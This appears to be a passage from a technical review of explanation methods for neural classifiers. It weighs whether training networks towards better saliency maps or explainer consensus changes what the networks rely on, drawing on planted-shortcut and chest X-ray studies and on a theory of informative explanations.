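Logit gradients often trace the object in an image, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit also acts as a rough model of what images of its class look like. To test this, they trained separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty that strengthens this image model, a penalty that weakens it, or a penalty on the gradient norm. They then started from random inputs and followed each network's gradients to generate images of the classes. A separate classifier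 recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the network with the strengthened image model, 80% from the gradient-norm network and 16% from the network with the weakened image model. Users may therefore learn more from clearer gradient maps about what a class looks like than about how the network separates it from other classes.

In another experiment, they used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the accuracy of the *ordinary* network on the result. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the gradient-norm network's gradients than when they were chosen using its own. This suggests that the two networks rely on roughly the same regions, and that the penalty mainly made the gradient a better guide to them. However, any map that marks the object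 would do well at finding unimportant background pixels, so the result is weak evidence about which parts of the object the networks rely on.

### Planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, come closest to testing whether better attributions go with a change in what the network relies on. They pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to recognise the item. They also planted shortcuts, cues that predict the class in the training data but have nothing to do with the item. The cue was a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a background type paired with each clothing type, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

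In one test set, the cue matched the class as often as it did in the training data. In the other, the cue was random and matched the class only 10% of the time, so a network that relied on it would lose accuracy. Naturally trained networks relied on the cues. As the cue matched more often in training, their accuracy rose on the first test set and fell on the second.

The researchers then added four training terms, one at a time, to a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and to a pre-trained vision transformer. All four use a mask $E$ that marks the clothing item. Let $a$ be the absolute gradient map, scaled to sum to 1.

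| Term | Added loss | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy on the item against a plain background | The network must recognise the item alone |
| Uncertainty | Distance from equal class probabilities when a disc covers the item | The network must not guess from the background |
| Invariance | $\lVert a \odot (1-E)\rVert_1$ | Attribution outside the item counts as an error |
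| Alignment | $1 - \cos(a, E)$ | The attribution map must resemble the mask |

The invariance and alignment terms act on the attributions, whereas sufficiency and uncertainty change the images the network learns from. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they raised accuracy on the images with random cues by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 points for training on masked images. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each term's weight by its accuracy on those same images, so all the accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated.

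Accuracy is only an indirect measure of what a network relies on, so the researchers also tested the networks on the item alone and the cue alone. The sufficiency term produced the clearest shift towards relying on the item, mainly for coloured squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. The invariance and alignment terms produced smaller and less consistent shifts. This test favours sufficiency because training with that term also uses images of an item against a plain background, but familiarity with such images can't explain the higher accuracy on ordinary images with random cues. Sufficiency did less well against the colour tint, which remains on the item after the background is removed.

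The training terms used the input gradient, and the attribution on the item rose in similar ways for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the change in the logit. If the network had stopped responding to the background, covering the background would have had less effect, and the scores from these three explainers should also have moved to the item.

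Dembinsky and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They altered pixels in order from the highest attribution score to the lowest, then in the reverse order, and compared how soon the predicted class changed. In one case, they combined all four terms to counter a coloured square that matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy with random squares improved, and both the network's reliance and the attributions shifted towards the item, but the faithfulness scores fell. The researchers explain this by saying that the attributions shifted more than the network's behaviour did. A naturally trained network can be a poor model and still score well on this test, because if it relies on the square, an attribution that highlights the square is faithful.

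Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. They trained attributions towards human masks, so their results apply only indirectly to consensus losses and stability penalties. A consensus loss sets no target for the attribution, so it does not directly train the network to highlight the object. It also compares explainers that use different inputs, which makes it harder to satisfy with a change confined to one small neighbourhood. However, the network can still satisfy the loss through the shared logit term, without changing any probability.

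### Shortcuts in X-rays

The earlier study *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found a similarly loose connection in medical images. The researchers combined chest X-rays from two sources and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the ill patients came from one source, and in the test data, 90% came from the other. A second dataset, on pneumonia, had the same kind of reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back. The masks covered the region with the relevant anatomy.

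The table shows AUC and overlap for each dataset. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and relying on the reversed shortcut gives a lower one. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the region with the highest gradient scores, divided by the total area the two cover.

| Training | AUC, two sources | Overlap, two sources | AUC, two views | Overlap, two views |
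|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

"Masked images" means training on X-rays with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff gives the network both the shuffled and the original X-ray and penalises differences between its internal representations of them. The last two methods penalise gradients outside the mask. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and the other method uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities. Adding the same function to both logits would not reduce either penalty.

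Training on masked images raised AUC on both datasets without improving the overlap. On the pneumonia data, ActDiff had the highest AUC but less overlap than natural training. Viviano and colleagues also trained on data in which neither source had more ill patients than the other. On that data, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. They conclude that attribution maps are a doubtful way to diagnose whether a network has learned a shortcut.

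On the pneumonia data, GradMask's AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, but natural training gave 0.20, which means the network was mostly relying on the shortcut. So the penalty did change the model, but it seems to have removed much of that reliance without training the network to recognise the disease.

The evidence is also limited because, on the heart data, the differences in AUC are about as large as the variation between the ten training runs. An explanation can also overlap with a mask and still be unfaithful if the network uses features outside the mask. Viviano and colleagues point out that filters learned from inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it. In an artificial dataset with a simple shortcut, however, networks whose explanations overlapped more with the mask did generalise better.

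### What an explanation reveals about a simpler function

The strongest theoretical case that training can produce a real improvement comes from Günther and colleagues, who call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction. Someone who already knows that the model belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal F$ can use the prediction at $x_0$ to narrow the class down to

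$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{h \in \mathcal F : h(x_0) = f(x_0)\},$$

and can then use the explanation to narrow it further, to the subset $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ of functions that also have the same attribution at $x_0$. Günther and colleagues measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\Big],$$

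where the $x_i$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

Under this definition, the gradient is not informative about a function known only to be differentiable. For any function that fits the random labels, one can bend a tiny region around $x_0$ until the gradient there matches, without changing the function at the other points. The same holds for functions that stay close to a straight line but may contain steep ripples, so overall simplicity is not enough. Knowing a limit on the gradient's length is not enough either, unless one also knows a limit $\beta$ on how much the gradient changes per unit of distance.

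A standard inequality shows what the limit $\beta$ adds:

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2 .$$

For $2x_1^2 + 3x_2$, $\beta$ is 4. The gradient at $(1,1)$ therefore predicts the output to within 0.02 at a distance of 0.1, but only to within 2 at a distance of 1. Halving the curvature would halve both errors. The gradient of a smoother network thus predicts nearby outputs more accurately, even if the scores are the same.

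This result supports curvature penalties more directly than consensus losses, because explainers can agree on a strongly curved function. Even with a curvature penalty, the user has to know the limit on curvature. Low curvature at the training images does not establish that limit, and a bound computed from the network's weights may be too loose to be useful. Günther and colleagues also allow for a local guarantee. If the gradient's length has a known limit everywhere, a developer can make the gradient at $x_0$ informative by certifying how fast the gradient changes within a stated radius of $x_0$.

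A different kind of simplicity matters for SHAP. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative about decision trees with a known maximum depth, if $n$ is large enough, but not about trees of unlimited depth. They also construct a case like the table above, in which two features are always equal. Changing the function only at inputs that never occur can then produce any SHAP attribution that the other functions in the class allow, so the scores provide no information about the function's values on real data.

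"Informative" is a weak requirement. An explanation meets it by ruling out enough functions to reduce the complexity even slightly, regardless of how much a person can learn from it. Günther and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

Some experiments described earlier also point to a real change in the model. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, so at least that share of the predictions must have changed. ExpO changed a house-price network's local coefficients, which suggests that the network's reliance on individual features shifted. Consensus training made PEAR's networks more linear on unseen data. PEAR's test with random features and Shah and colleagues' retraining test are less conclusive, because neither measures what the original network relied on.

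### Agreement as evidence after training for it

Explainers that agree closely can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns, and the shared logit term is an example. For the logit $x_1 + 5x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, all six explainers from the first section return $(1,5)$. They all rank $x_2$ as most important, although it has no effect on the probabilities because every class's logit includes the same $5x_2$.

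Even so, agreement that nobody has trained for can be good evidence that explanations are correct. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated datasets in which they knew how each feature affects the outcome. For each dataset, they took models of several types with almost the same accuracy, ranked the features by average SHAP or LIME score for each model, and measured how well the rankings matched. The table shows how strongly correct explanations correlated with this agreement and with agreement between the models' predictions.

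| Explainer | What the models agree on | Correlation with correct importance ranking | Correlation with correct direction of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Agreement was thus a good guide to which features matter but a poor guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Wang and colleagues treat low agreement as a warning and do not claim that high agreement guarantees a correct explanation.

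Applying this result to consensus training means extrapolating in two ways. Wang and colleagues used one explainer to compare different models, while a consensus loss compares different explainers on one model. They also called an explanation correct if it matched the process that generated the data, but a faithful attribution has to match the model, which may have learned something else.

Optimising for agreement also makes it less informative. In the simulations, training did not reward agreement, so if separately trained models still arrived at the same ranking, the data was probably the cause. With a consensus loss, the shared ranking could instead result from the training objective.

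Suppose, for illustration, that half of all explanations are correct, and that explainers agree on 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. Agreement then raises the probability that an explanation is correct from 50% to $0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75\%$. If consensus training makes the explainers agree on 95% of both kinds, agreement leaves the probability at 50%. If training also raises the share of correct explanations to 80%, users are better off on average, but they still can't use agreement to judge whether a particular explanation is correct.

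The correlation in the simulations may therefore not hold after training, and no published study seems to have tested whether it does. One could train several networks with the same consensus loss and compare their feature rankings, as Wang and colleagues did for untuned models. Disagreement between the networks would still be a warning, but agreement would be harder to interpret because the loss might push them all towards the same kind of solution regardless of the data.

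### Checks that can tell the cases apart

A simple first check is to apply explainers that were not in the loss. They should work differently from the explainers used in training, so after training on gradients, occlusion or SHAP is a stronger test than SmoothGrad. They should also score probabilities or differences between logits, so that any term shared by all the logits cancels. If only the gradient-based attributions improve, as mostly happened with the attribution terms of Dembinsky and colleagues, the network has probably changed less than its saliency maps suggest. PEAR looks better by this standard because LIME and SHAP also came to agree more, although the uncertainty about logits remains.

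Removing or changing features measures reliance without any explainer. For feature $i$, one can replace its value by that of a randomly chosen example, $x'_i$, and record the average change in the predicted probability $p$:

$$\rho_i = \mathbb E\,\big|p(x) - p(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_d)\big| .$$

Comparing $\rho_i$ before and after training shows whether the network's reliance on its features has changed, and comparing $\rho_i$ with the attributions each time shows whether the attributions have come to reflect that reliance more accurately. Networks can respond erratically to altered inputs, so the results should be similar across several kinds of replacement. When features are strongly correlated, replacing them together keeps the inputs realistic, but only separate replacements can show which of them the network uses.

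A comparison with the naturally trained network should be made prediction by prediction, because networks with similar accuracy can disagree on many examples. On California Housing, PEAR's networks had an accuracy of 84.9% with natural training and 83.2% with consensus training. With two classes, networks with these accuracies could disagree on anywhere from 1.7% to 31.9% of the test examples, depending on how far their errors overlap. Comparing several naturally trained networks with different starting weights would show how much disagreement arises without any consensus loss. Attributions can be compared with Srinivas and Fleuret's cross-network test. If the new network's attributions predict the old network's response to missing features better than the old attributions do, training has probably improved the explanations more than it has changed which features the network relies on.

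Planted shortcuts provide the most direct test, since the researcher knows which cue the network ought to ignore. One could repeat the experiment of Dembinsky and colleagues with a consensus loss or a stability penalty in place of the mask-based terms, then measure accuracy with random cues and with the cue alone. No one appears to have published such a test. Adversarial training with small per-pixel changes might make the network rely more on a bright coloured square, because such changes can't easily hide it. A consensus loss might have the same effect, because explainers' results have little room to differ when a network relies almost entirely on one simple cue. The easiest way to raise agreement could therefore be to rely more on the shortcut.
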